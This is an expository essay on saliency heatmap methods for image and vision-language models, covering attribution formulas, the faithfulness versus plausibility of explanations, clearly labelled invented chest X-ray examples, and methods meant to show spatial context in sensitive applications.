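# Saliency heatmaps in sensitive applications: showing the context behind a prediction

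## How heatmaps are made and when they are faithful

A saliency heatmap is a coloured overlay on a machine-learning model's input that shows how much each part supposedly mattered to the output. The input is usually an image, but it can also be text, with the colours laid over words. For example, if a hospital's model gives a chest X-ray a high score for a collapsed lung, the heatmap marks in red the regions that drove the score. Engineers use heatmaps to find faults in a model, while doctors and other users receive them as explanations of individual results.

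The colours in a heatmap are computed by an attribution method. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 papers on such methods and points out that different methods can give different maps for the same model and image. No heatmap can show everything that happens inside a network, so each method keeps some information about the model and discards the rest. Readers therefore need to know what quantity the colours stand for. This matters most when the right answer depends on context, meaning whatever in the input lies outside the object being judged, and how the objects are arranged. Users often turn to a heatmap to learn whether a model relied on the object or on its surroundings.

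### Five ways to score an input

An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out one number, a score, for each class it knows. The simplest attribution method asks how steeply that score changes with each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, which multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. There the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score. If $S_c$ is the score for class $c$ and $I$ the image, the map's value at row $i$ and column $j$ is

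$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

where $k$ runs over the colour channels. One backward pass through the network yields all the values, one per pixel, which is as fine a grain as an image allows. A bright pixel is one where a tiny change would move the score a lot. Since the formula takes the absolute value, the map does not show whether the change would push the score up or down.

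Steepness is a poor guide to contribution, however. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for any larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the derivative is therefore zero, and a gradient map would mark $x$ as irrelevant even though nothing else could have produced the output. The same can happen in a large network whose score has levelled off.

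Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output and $\alpha$ is how far along the path the calculation is. In the one-input case, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole rise in the output. In general, the values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the baseline, a property called completeness. The map again has one value per pixel, and computing it takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network.

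The heatmap depends on the baseline, which for photographs is usually a black image. Boggust and colleagues warn that black pixels in an X-ray are meaningful and may indicate a fracture. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero for a black pixel on a black baseline, so those pixels receive zero attribution regardless of how the model used them.

Integrated Gradients has stronger mathematical support than most of its rivals. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that add up slopes along a single path, only the straight path always gives equal credit to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy from 2026, lists further proofs of this kind but notes that each one fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Other methods can therefore divide the credit differently. Suppose a model's output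 is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline sets both to 0, and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while a rival rule, which averages over every order in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". When an output depends on a combination of two inputs, the split between them is partly a convention.

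Grad-CAM works on larger units than pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a small grid that records where in the image the filter's pattern turned up. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, on the reasoning that these filters respond to things like object parts and still preserve their position. The method first gives each feature map a weight, the average of the derivatives of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ cells of the grid, and then adds the weighted maps together and sets negative totals to zero:

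$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result shows where the image contains patterns that count towards the class. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and software then stretches the grid into soft blobs. A blob of that size can show where a cat is, but not why the network chose "tiger cat" over some other cat. The advantage of these maps over many pixel-level maps is that they differ by class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for each class covers the matching animal. Without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question, but the ReLU also removes regions that count against the class on balance.

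All three of these methods rely on derivatives. Occlusion does without them. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the network's output at each position. If $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with the square at position $p$, the score for that position is the drop

$$\Delta_p = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus p})$$

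where $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$. They introduced the technique to find out whether a classifier was really locating the object or just using the surrounding context. In one of their photographs, of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" fall sharply, and with the ball still visible the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In another, of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, yet the output was most sensitive to the wheel. What excites a part of the network most and what the answer depends on can be different things.

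The size of the square sets the resolution of an occlusion map, and a smaller square means running the network more times. According to Selvaraju and colleagues, Grad-CAM produces very similar maps with several orders of magnitude less computation. In occlusion, the training data may not have included grey squares, so the square itself may cause part of the drop in the score. And if either of two regions is enough to support the answer, covering them one at a time causes no drop, so the map highlights neither.

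Many newer image models are transformers, and these seem to come with a heatmap already built in. A transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each by a vector. At every layer, each vector takes in a weighted mixture of the others. The weights are the attention, and Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out the standard calculation, which in expanded form is

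$$a_t = \frac{\exp(h_t \cdot Q/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_s \exp(h_s \cdot Q/\sqrt{m})}$$

Here $h_t$ is a vector for patch $t$, $Q$ is a vector for the position gathering information, and $m$ is the number of entries in each. The weights are positive and add up to one. Laid over the image, they show how much each patch contributed to one mixture at one layer, but not how that mixture affected the output.

There is a further difficulty: by the upper layers the vectors are already blends of many patches, so a high weight on one of them no longer points to one place in the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the effect in a six-layer text model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced the words of a sentence one at a time with a placeholder, noted how far the prediction moved, and compared the resulting ranking of words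 with the ranking by attention. Over 2,000 sentences the average rank correlation for the last layer was only 0.29 (1 would be perfect agreement). Their correction, attention rollout, averages the attention matrix $A$ of each layer with the identity matrix $I$, to allow for the part of each vector that passes through unmixed, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I$$

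Rollout raised the correlation to 0.71. The gain did not carry over to a sentence sentiment classifier, where Abnar and Zuidema compared the rankings with input gradients and found correlations of 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

Rollout is still an approximation. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as describing only the flow through attention, which may differ from what happens to the vectors inside the network. Rollout is also not class-specific, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes, so the map is the same whichever answer the user wants explained. Some later variants multiply in class-specific gradients to address this.

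Jain and Wallace had a more basic objection to attention as explanation. In one negative film review, their model put most of its attention on "waste", which looks like a good reason for the verdict. When they constructed different weights that favoured "was", the output stayed at 0.01. The two words cannot both be responsible for the verdict. The experiment used recurrent networks, an older design for text, and attention was more reliable as an explanation in simpler networks, so the result is only a warning for image transformers.

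### Faithful and plausible

A map that looks right may not show how the model made its prediction, so appearance is a poor basis for choosing among the many maps available. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They were writing about language models, but the terms apply equally well to images. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, describe a map as plausible if its bright pixels fall on the object a person would look at, and faithful if those pixels are important to the model.

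Looking at a heatmap can test only its plausibility, because viewers compare the coloured regions with their own idea of where the evidence ought to be, not with what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not have needed one. Medical expertise does not help, since a radiologist knows which parts of an X-ray bear on a diagnosis but not which parts the model relied on. That knowledge is least useful when the model has gone wrong, because a faithful map of a bad decision should look implausible.

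A localization score measures how far a heatmap overlaps a region that an expert has outlined, so it is still a measure of plausibility. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed the problem in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, where their heatmap also highlighted the leaf under the insect. The leaf may well have contributed to the prediction, but a score that counts only pixels on the butterfly would penalize the map for including it. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) found that a gain in plausibility did not bring a consistent gain in faithfulness. They trained a brain-tumour classifier with an added objective that encourages its heatmaps to stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The brightest point fell inside the tumour in 36% of its heatmaps, against 27% for a classifier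 trained without that objective. Of three tests of whether the highlighted areas affected the output, one improved, one got worse and one did not change.

Even if people work better with the maps, the maps may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

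Testing faithfulness requires changing the model or its input. A perturbation test hides or restores parts of the input in the order the heatmap ranks them and records how the output changes, to check whether the parts ranked higher mattered more. These tests are imperfect for the same reason as the grey square, and Nielsen and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on the best one. Many also rely on the assumption that each part contributes independently of the rest, which is doubtful wherever context matters. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. Any map simplifies the model, so it will always fail on some input. In practice, it needs to be faithful enough to be useful for the particular model and type of input.

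### A worked example: the chest tube

The following numbers are invented. A model examines chest X-rays for collapsed lung, in which air escapes into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube through the chest wall to drain the air, and the tube is visible on later X-rays. The model gives one X-ray with a visible tube a score of 0.90. A tester then covers two regions of the image, one at a time.

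| X-ray given to the model (invented figures) | Score for collapsed lung | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | – |
| Edge of the lung hidden | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Chest tube hidden | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Suppose two attribution methods produce different maps. The first highlights the edge of the lung, where a radiologist looks for the collapse. This map is plausible but, on these figures, unfaithful, because the score hardly depends on that region. The second highlights the tube. It looks wrong to a radiologist, because a tube is a sign of treatment already given and not evidence about the present state of the lung. But it is the faithful map, because the tube accounts for a drop in the score twelve times as large as the lung edge does. A map that highlighted both equally would be more faithful than the first and less faithful than the second.

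The score may be correct, since this patient probably had a collapsed lung, which is why the tube is there. But the model has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sound reason for the decision. Patients who haven't been treated yet need the model most, and because they have no tube, their scores could be far too low. A radiologist who sees the tube map has grounds to distrust the model on such patients, while one who sees the lung map is falsely reassured.

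Two more tests would help check this reading. Covering an equally large patch of empty background would show how much of the 0.60 comes from the cover itself, and covering both regions together would show whether the lung edge matters more when the tube is hidden.

Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) report a real case like this example in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*. They trained models on public collections of chest X-rays to detect pneumothorax, the medical name for the air around the lung. On some images, both Grad-CAM and a class-specific version of attention rollout highlighted a chest tube instead of the collapse. The researchers noticed this because the maps looked odd, and covering the tube is how one would confirm that the model relied on it. The argument above still holds, because a map that looks right gives viewers no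 reason to run that check, although it could be just as unfaithful.

Even a faithful heatmap doesn't show how the model used the region it highlights, so the reader has to guess. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines text models in which one component selects some words and another predicts from those words alone. The selection is faithful in the accepted sense, because the predictor receives nothing else. But for one such model, the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves, were enough to guess the label of film reviews correctly 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. The predictor could in principle have been using the positions while its users assumed it was using the words. In the X-ray example, the heatmap would look the same whether the model treated the tube as a sign of disease or recognised a treated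 patient and made allowance for it. A radiologist who sees the tube highlighted might therefore assume that the model had allowed for treatment when it had actually counted the tube as evidence of disease.

### What makes an application sensitive

An application is sensitive when the model's output feeds into a decision that affects a person's health, safety or rights, and when somebody must be able to reject that output if it is wrong. An unfaithful heatmap in a film recommender, by contrast, has few consequences. In medicine, Wollek and colleagues describe how a radiologist who can see that the model's only evidence for a collapsed lung is a chest tube can confidently overrule it. In a legal setting, Jacovi and Goldberg explain that a person might dispute a decision by pointing to something the model wrongly ignored or by arguing that the highlighted evidence does not support the result.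 Both objections assume that the model used the highlighted evidence.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but false, the judge loses the best chance to question the prediction, and the defendant suffers the consequences. Someone other than the first recipient may also need to reject the output, such as an investigator reviewing a car's recorded images after a crash, or a reviewer hearing an appeal after a platform removes a post.

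## What it means for an explanation to show context

A surveillance system may correctly detect a knife and still be wrong to raise an alarm, because the person holding it is walking away from everyone else in view. Anyone disputing the alarm needs to know whether the model used the surroundings in its prediction. Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024), in *Position*, argue that the common heatmap methods do not show this, and that researchers should not explain vision models without showing it. How far they are right depends on the kind of context and on what the explanation is meant to show.

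### Kinds of context

Tomaszewska and Biecek distinguish semantic context (which things appear together), spatial context (how they are placed) and scale context (how large they are compared with something of known size). The names come from a 2010 survey by Galleguillos and Belongie, who built on a psychological study of how people perceive scenes. Tomaszewska and Biecek add the subdivisions. The table gives an example of each kind from a sensitive application; the examples with an asterisk are not from their paper.

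| Kind of context | What matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Which things appear together | A chest tube on an X-ray makes a collapsed lung more likely* |
| Spatial: distance | How far apart things are, or whether they touch | A pedestrian holds a stick and may cross slowly, or the stick is part of a street sign |
| Spatial: inside or outside | Whether one thing contains another | A pedestrian stands inside or outside the car's lane* |
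| Spatial: order | The sequence of things along a line | Seen from the car, a child is in front of a parked van or behind it* |
| Spatial: orientation | Which way things face | A person with a knife faces another person or faces away |
| Spatial: neighbourhood | What lies directly around a region | The tissue around a small patch of a microscope slide may help a model decide whether the patch contains a tumour |
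| Scale | Size relative to a known object | A close-up of a mole shows how big it is only if a ruler lies beside it* |

Distance can also involve many objects. For example, whether lesions are clustered or scattered helps determine the stage of a disease, and therefore the choice of treatment.

A heatmap can display some kinds of context much more easily than others. Semantic context and neighbourhood concern places in the image, so if a tube or a strip of tissue mattered, the map can colour it. Tomaszewska and Biecek accept that existing methods could show whether a model relies on a neighbourhood. In an earlier study with a colleague, they trained a model on tissue patches together with the surrounding tissue, then cut the surroundings away bit by bit and recorded how performance changed. Orientation, order and distance are harder to display because they are relations between things, and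 a heatmap can colour two objects but not the fact that one faces the other. Scale is also a relation, since it depends on comparing one object with another.

### The same objects, arranged differently

Their main argument concerns these relations. It runs as follows:

1. Take two images that contain the same objects in different arrangements, and suppose the correct labels differ for that reason. Tomaszewska and Biecek draw two triangles, set at a different angle to each other in each image.
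2. A model labels both images correctly, so the arrangement must have decided its output.
3. A heatmap scores places in the image. In both cases it will highlight the two triangles and nothing else.
4. Naming the highlighted things does not help, because the answer is "two triangles" both times.
5. The two explanations therefore have the same content although the outputs differ, and neither mentions the arrangement.

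They conclude that explanations should move from showing where the model found its evidence to showing how the objects relate to each other. They compare these relations to interaction terms in statistics, which capture the effect two inputs have together beyond their separate effects.

One might reply that the map lies on top of the image, so anybody can see how the triangles are placed. That is true, but seeing the arrangement is different from knowing that the model depended on it. A small invented example shows what gets lost. Let $d$ be +1 if the person with the knife faces right and −1 if that person faces left. Let $s$ be +1 if the other person stands on the right and −1 if that person stands on the left. Now compare two models:

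$$f_1 = d \cdot s, \qquad f_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(d + s)$$

$f_1$ depends on the arrangement, since its output is 1 whenever the knife holder faces the other person, whichever side the holder is on. $f_2$ adds up two separate cues and favours the right. If $d$ and $s$ are both +1, each model's output is 1. Suppose an attribution method averages over the orders of switching on the inputs, as the alternative to Integrated Gradients does, and treats an input that is off as equally likely to be +1 or −1. In $f_1$, the first input switched on changes nothing and the second accounts for the whole output, so each gets ½ on average. In $f_2$, each input adds ½ regardless of the order. The two heatmaps are therefore identical, even though mirroring the image leaves the output of $f_1$ at 1 and changes that of $f_2$ to −1. A separate score for the pair of inputs would distinguish the models, because the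 joint effect is 1 in $f_1$ and 0 in $f_2$.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, looked for this kind of loss in trained networks. They used short sequences of symbols labelled by logical rules such as AND, OR and "exactly one", with some extra inputs that did not affect the label. A necessary input should never score lower than one of these irrelevant ones. In an earlier study of the same design, every method they tried missed some necessary information. The 2025 paper extends the work to 14 methods that give one score per input, and many of them did worse when the label required several inputs together than when any one of several was enough. Scores for pairs of inputs helped to distinguish the logical rules. These results show that the loss occurs in trained networks, but not how often it matters in X-rays or street scenes, which are very different from sequences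 of symbols.

### Tests on images

Tomaszewska and Biecek tested the third step of the argument, a prediction about what heatmaps will look like, on a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a vision transformer. They fine-tuned both on two tasks. In KITTI, a set of images recorded from a car, the models classified the distance to the nearest vehicle into one of several ranges. In dSprites, a set of artificial images of simple shapes, they did the same for the angle of a shape. Tomaszewska and Biecek then applied five methods to images that the models had classified correctly: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, GradientSHAP (which averages gradients over several baselines) and LIME (which hides segments of the image and fits a simple model to the network's responses).

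They judged the resulting maps inaccurate, vague and hard to interpret. In a KITTI image where the nearest vehicle was between 8 and 20 metres away, LIME highlighted that vehicle, but nothing in the map showed that its distance mattered. They suggest that a model that only had to tell cars from planes might produce the same map.

This evidence is thin because it rests on a few maps judged by eye, with no scores. On accuracy, the paper says only that the models did about as well as in earlier work. Tomaszewska and Biecek did not train the car-or-plane model whose map they imagined. The tasks also fit the argument poorly, since it is about several objects in different arrangements. A dSprites image contains one shape, and the KITTI distance is measured from the camera to one vehicle. A network might estimate that distance from the vehicle's size and its height in the frame. If so, a heatmap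 can do little better than highlight the vehicle.

Two preprints from 2026 measure the problem in models that take an image and a question. In *CREG*, Tan, Feng and Du (2026) asked the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. They divided the area around the reference object into eight compass sectors and added up the attribution in each, giving less weight to places further away. The sector with the most attribution should point towards the other object. Random scores gave an average error of about 90 degrees. The best attribution method on each of three datasets was off by 47 to 61 degrees, while an artificial map that filled in the box around the other object was off by only 14 to 33 degrees.

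That comparison also shows a weakness in the measure. A map can point the right way just by highlighting the second object, which a map for plain object recognition would also do. In a more direct test, Tan and colleagues kept the image fixed and computed the map for a different answer, such as "right" instead of "left". The compass barely changed, and their score for whether it followed the new direction was 24.9%, against 25% by chance. Swapping the two objects in the wording of the question moved the peak by 98.5 degrees on average, so the maps were somewhat sensitive to the relation. Tan and colleagues draw conclusions only about the maps. The model may well represent direction internally in a way that current methods don't reveal.

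Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, made the most direct test by comparing a model that uses the arrangement with one that ignores it. They trained two copies of the same network on questions about coloured shapes in a grid, such as how many red squares are left of the blue circle. The first copy's training images also had red squares in the wrong places, so the network had to take position into account. In the second copy's images, every red square was in the right place, so counting red squares was enough. The second copy answered every question correctly on images like those it was trained on. On images like the first copy's, its accuracy fell to 49%, although it still correctly answered every question that did not involve position.

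The maps should therefore have looked very different for the two copies. Belsare and colleagues measured what share of the highlighting fell on the objects that determine the answer. With MultiViz, it was about 44% for both copies. With MultiSHAP, it was 62% for the copy that used position and 69% for the one that only counted, so the map looked better for the copy with the shortcut. MultiSHAP also highlighted red squares in the wrong places when explaining the copy that had learned to exclude them. Shapes on a grid are much simpler than street scenes, and the study used a single network design, but its results support the complaint that heatmaps fail to show whether the arrangement mattered.

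They also show a gap in the inference in step 2. Correct labels don't establish that the arrangement decided the output, because the second copy labeled all of its own images correctly without using the arrangement.

### Context used and context that should be used

People who want an explanation to "show the context" may want to see the context the model used, which is a demand for faithfulness. Or they may want to see the context a sound decision should use, which depends only on the task and is the same for every model. Tomaszewska and Biecek tend to conflate the two. They reason that because the correct label depends on the arrangement, an explanation of the model ought to show the arrangement. But if the model reached the label by counting red squares, a faithful explanation has to leave the arrangement out, and including it would make the model look better than it is.

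Attribution methods cannot determine which context is legitimate for a model to use. That judgment requires knowledge of the task and, in medicine, input from doctors. Tomaszewska and Biecek propose that evaluators either decide beforehand whether spatial context matters for a task or apply context-sensitive tools to every model and examine the results afterwards. The second approach may reveal relations that nobody had thought of, but it can show only what a model relies on, so someone still has to decide whether the model should rely on it.

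Together, the two distinctions give four cases. The table applies when the reader has learned what the model used from a faithful explanation or tests.

| | The context is legitimate | The context is a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **The model used it** | It counts in favour of the output. Check that the model interpreted it correctly. | Discount the output as far as it depends on the cue, and test the model on inputs without it. |
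| **The model did not use it** | The output ignores something a sound decision needs. Judge the case afresh, even if the output may be right. | This cue is no reason to doubt the output, but others may be. |

An alarm that depends on which way the person holding the knife faces belongs in the top left cell. An alarm triggered by any knife near any person belongs in the cell below it. This second alarm will often be right, because many such scenes are dangerous, but an operator should not treat it as a judgement about the threat. The collapsed-lung score that depends on a chest tube belongs in the top right cell.

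The bottom row is harder to establish from a heatmap because the reader must infer it from what is missing. A dark patch over the tube does not prove that the model ignored it, because the edge of the lung may have been enough to support the score without it. The problem is worse for arrangement. A map that highlights the knife and both people could come from a model that takes their orientation into account or from one that does not. A reader therefore cannot tell the two cells in the left column apart from the map alone, although they lead to opposite conclusions. To distinguish them, a tester would have to change the arrangement, for instance by turning the person with the knife around, and see whether the output changes.

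It is tempting to let the model's accuracy decide, and treat context as legitimate when the answer is right and as a shortcut when it is wrong. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, sort heatmaps partly along these lines. They compare the set $S$ of pixels that a map highlights with the set $G$ that people have marked as relevant, using measures such as

$$\text{saliency coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{ground truth coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}$$

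Saliency coverage is low when most of the highlighting lies outside the marked region. Ground truth coverage is low when the map misses most of that region. If both are zero, all the highlighting is on the background. Boggust and colleagues identify eight recurring patterns by combining these measures with whether the output was correct. When a model was right and the overlap was low, the background often held helpful context, such as the train tracks around an electric locomotive. When it was wrong, the model had sometimes relied improperly on the background, such as using snow to predict "arctic fox".

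Such sorting is a quick way to find images that deserve a closer look, but a correct prediction does not show that the model relied on legitimate evidence. The model that relied on a chest tube may also have been right about its patient, and its heatmap would then fall in the same group as the one for the train tracks. Even the tracks are doubtful evidence, since a locomotive in a museum hall may not have any. The sorting also depends on the choice of $G$. Boggust and colleagues used boxes drawn around the object for photographs and the outline of the lesion for skin images. Relevant surroundings, like the leaf under the butterfly, then count as background.

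### Different questions, different maps

Users often want to know something more specific than why the model gave a certain output, and the context that belongs in the answer changes with the question. Tomaszewska and Biecek give the example of rollerblades, which are shoes with wheels. They expect a heatmap to highlight the wheels if the model only has to tell rollerblades from shoes, and to highlight the shoe as well if it has to tell rollerblades from cats.

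Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, turn this observation into a taxonomy with two axes. The first axis, the reference frame, separates pointwise explanations, which answer "why A?", from contrastive ones, which answer "why A and not B?". The second axis, granularity, is whether the question concerns a single class, such as "sports car", or a group, such as "car". To compute a map for a given question, they keep the attribution method and change the quantity it explains. In the table, $f_c$ is the model's score for class $c$.

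| Question | Quantity to explain |
|---|---|
| Why a sports car? | $f_A$ |
| Why a sports car and not a convertible? | $f_A - f_B$ |
| Why a sports car and not another car? | $f_A - \sum_{c \in G} f_c$, where $G$ holds the other cars |
| Why a car? | $\sum_{c \in G_A} f_c$, where $G_A$ holds all the cars |
| Why a car and not a truck? | $\sum_{c \in G_A} f_c - \sum_{c \in G_B} f_c$, where $G_B$ holds the trucks |

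For Grad-CAM, this means taking derivatives of the score for A minus the score for B. Differentiation is linear, so the contrastive map is the map for A minus the map for B, provided that both leave out the final ReLU. Elisha and colleagues leave it out because negative values in the contrastive map mark regions that favour B. Regions that support both classes equally cancel out.

This cancellation matters a great deal for context. Doctors use chest tubes to drain fluid from around the lung as well as air. Imagine a model that has learned to associate the tube with both conditions, with these invented scores:

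| X-ray given to the model (invented figures) | Collapsed lung | Fluid around the lung | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Chest tube hidden | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Drop | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

An occlusion map for "why a collapsed lung?" would show the tube brightly, with a drop of 0.60. A map for "why a collapsed lung and not fluid?" would leave it almost dark, with a drop of 0.05. Both maps are faithful to this model, but a radiologist who mistook the second for an answer to the first question would conclude that the model hardly uses the tube. Most heatmaps come without the question they answer, which makes them easy to misread.

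An explanation at the wrong level of detail can also mislead. Elisha and colleagues point out that fur texture may help distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat. They suggest that in medicine, clinicians might prefer explanations at the level of an organ, while patients might want to know about a particular lesion.

Elisha and colleagues devised four perturbation tests to compare methods, one for each type of question beyond the plain "why A?". The tests black out the most highlighted 10% of the pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and summarise how the relevant scores change. For "why a car?", the result is the average fall in the scores of all the car classes. They ran the tests on four networks and three collections of photographs, and Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) came first throughout. On the test of why one class rather than another, with ResNet-50 and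 the ImageNet photographs, IIA scored 25.07, against 22.64 for Grad-CAM and 13.48 for Integrated Gradients.

The taxonomy is more convincing than this ranking. Three of the four authors had helped to develop IIA. When it came only third on an older contrastive measure, they took this as a sign that the measure was flawed, partly because the result did not fit how focused its maps look. This amounts to using plausibility to judge a test of faithfulness. The taxonomy starts from what users want to know, but the evaluation relies on perturbation alone, so it does not establish that people find the right map for their question or understand it better when they have it.

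A contrastive question doesn't solve the problem of arrangement either. An operator who asks "why an alarm and not no alarm?" is asking what separates a threatening scene from a harmless one with the same people and the same knife. The contrastive map removes evidence common to both answers, but it still gives one score to each place in the image. It might highlight the knife holder's face and shoulders, but the operator would still have to guess that the alarm depended on the direction they point in relative to the other person. To show that, a method would have to score the relations themselves or state them in words.

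## Methods built to show context

Several methods show more than an ordinary heatmap does about how a model used an object's surroundings. Some still highlight regions of the image but mark the object and its surroundings separately. Others describe in words how things in the image are arranged, or change the image and record how the output changes. The methods differ in the kinds of context they can express and in how thoroughly their developers checked the explanations against the model.

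### The smallest surroundings that are enough

*Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) introduces grid saliency, a method for explaining segmentation networks, which assign every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or rider. The method leaves one object visible and hides everything else. It then searches for the smallest part of the surroundings that must be restored for the network to be as confident about the object as it was with the full image.

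Let $x$ be the image, $R$ a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $\tilde{x}$ the image with a single colour painted over everything outside the object. A second mask $M$, with values between 0 and 1, restores parts of the surroundings:

$$x_M = x \circ M + \tilde{x} \circ (1 - M)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The heatmap is the mask that minimises

$$\lambda \, \|M\|_1 + \frac{\big\| R \circ \max\big(f_c(x) - f_c(x_M),\, 0\big) \big\|_1}{\|R\|_1}$$

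Here $f_c$ is the score for class $c$ at each pixel, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The first term penalizes every piece of context restored, with a weight set by $\lambda$. The second is the average shortfall in the score over the object's pixels. Because of the maximum, a score above the original counts as zero shortfall.

For example, suppose the mask has 16 cells, $\lambda$ is 0.05, and the network gives a cyclist a score of 0.90 for "rider" in the full image and 0.50 with all the surroundings hidden. Restoring the one cell that contains the bicycle raises the score to 0.88. The penalty is then 0.40 for hiding all the surroundings, 16 × 0.05 = 0.80 for restoring them all, and 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 for restoring only the bicycle. The last penalty is the lowest, so the map highlights the bicycle. If the score had stayed at 0.90 with all the surroundings hidden, the map would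 be empty, meaning the network did not need them.

When either of two regions is enough on its own for the prediction, occlusion highlights neither. Grid saliency's search also partly avoids this problem, since it would highlight one of the regions but not the other.

To test whether the maps show context that a network uses, Hoyer and colleagues put handwritten digits from the MNIST collection on backgrounds with one texture in the upper half and another in the lower half. In the unbiased images, every texture was equally likely with every digit. In the strongly biased images, a certain texture appeared if and only if a certain digit did. In the weakly biased images, the texture always appeared with that digit but also appeared with others. They made both biased versions for each of 50 pairings of digit and texture and trained networks on them.

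On unbiased images, these networks segmented the affected digit less well than networks trained without the planted cue, and the stronger bias made segmentation worse, so they had learned to use the texture. Hoyer and colleagues then measured how much of the highlighting outside the digit fell in the half with the planted texture. Random highlighting would score about 0.5. Grid saliency scored above 0.9 with both the strong and the weak bias, while plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, stayed near 0.5. Integrated Gradients heavily highlighted the surroundings of digits both with and without a planted cue, which makes heavy highlighting there hard to interpret.

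This is good evidence of faithfulness because the experimenters knew which cue the networks had learned. But it was an easy test of location because the mask had only 4 by 4 cells and the cue filled half of the background. Hoyer and colleagues kept the mask coarse on purpose, since a fine mask lets the search exploit quirks of the network unrelated to the image's content.

They also applied the method to 500 street scenes from the Cityscapes collection, for which the correct heatmaps are unknown, and measured how much of the highlighting fell on each kind of object. For riders that the network labelled correctly, 22% of the highlighting fell on bicycles. For riders it mistook for pedestrians, 10% fell on bicycles and 24% on buildings. These figures are consistent with the network relying on bicycles to recognise riders. But they are averages over different scenes, and the mislabelled riders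 may have had less of the bicycle in view.

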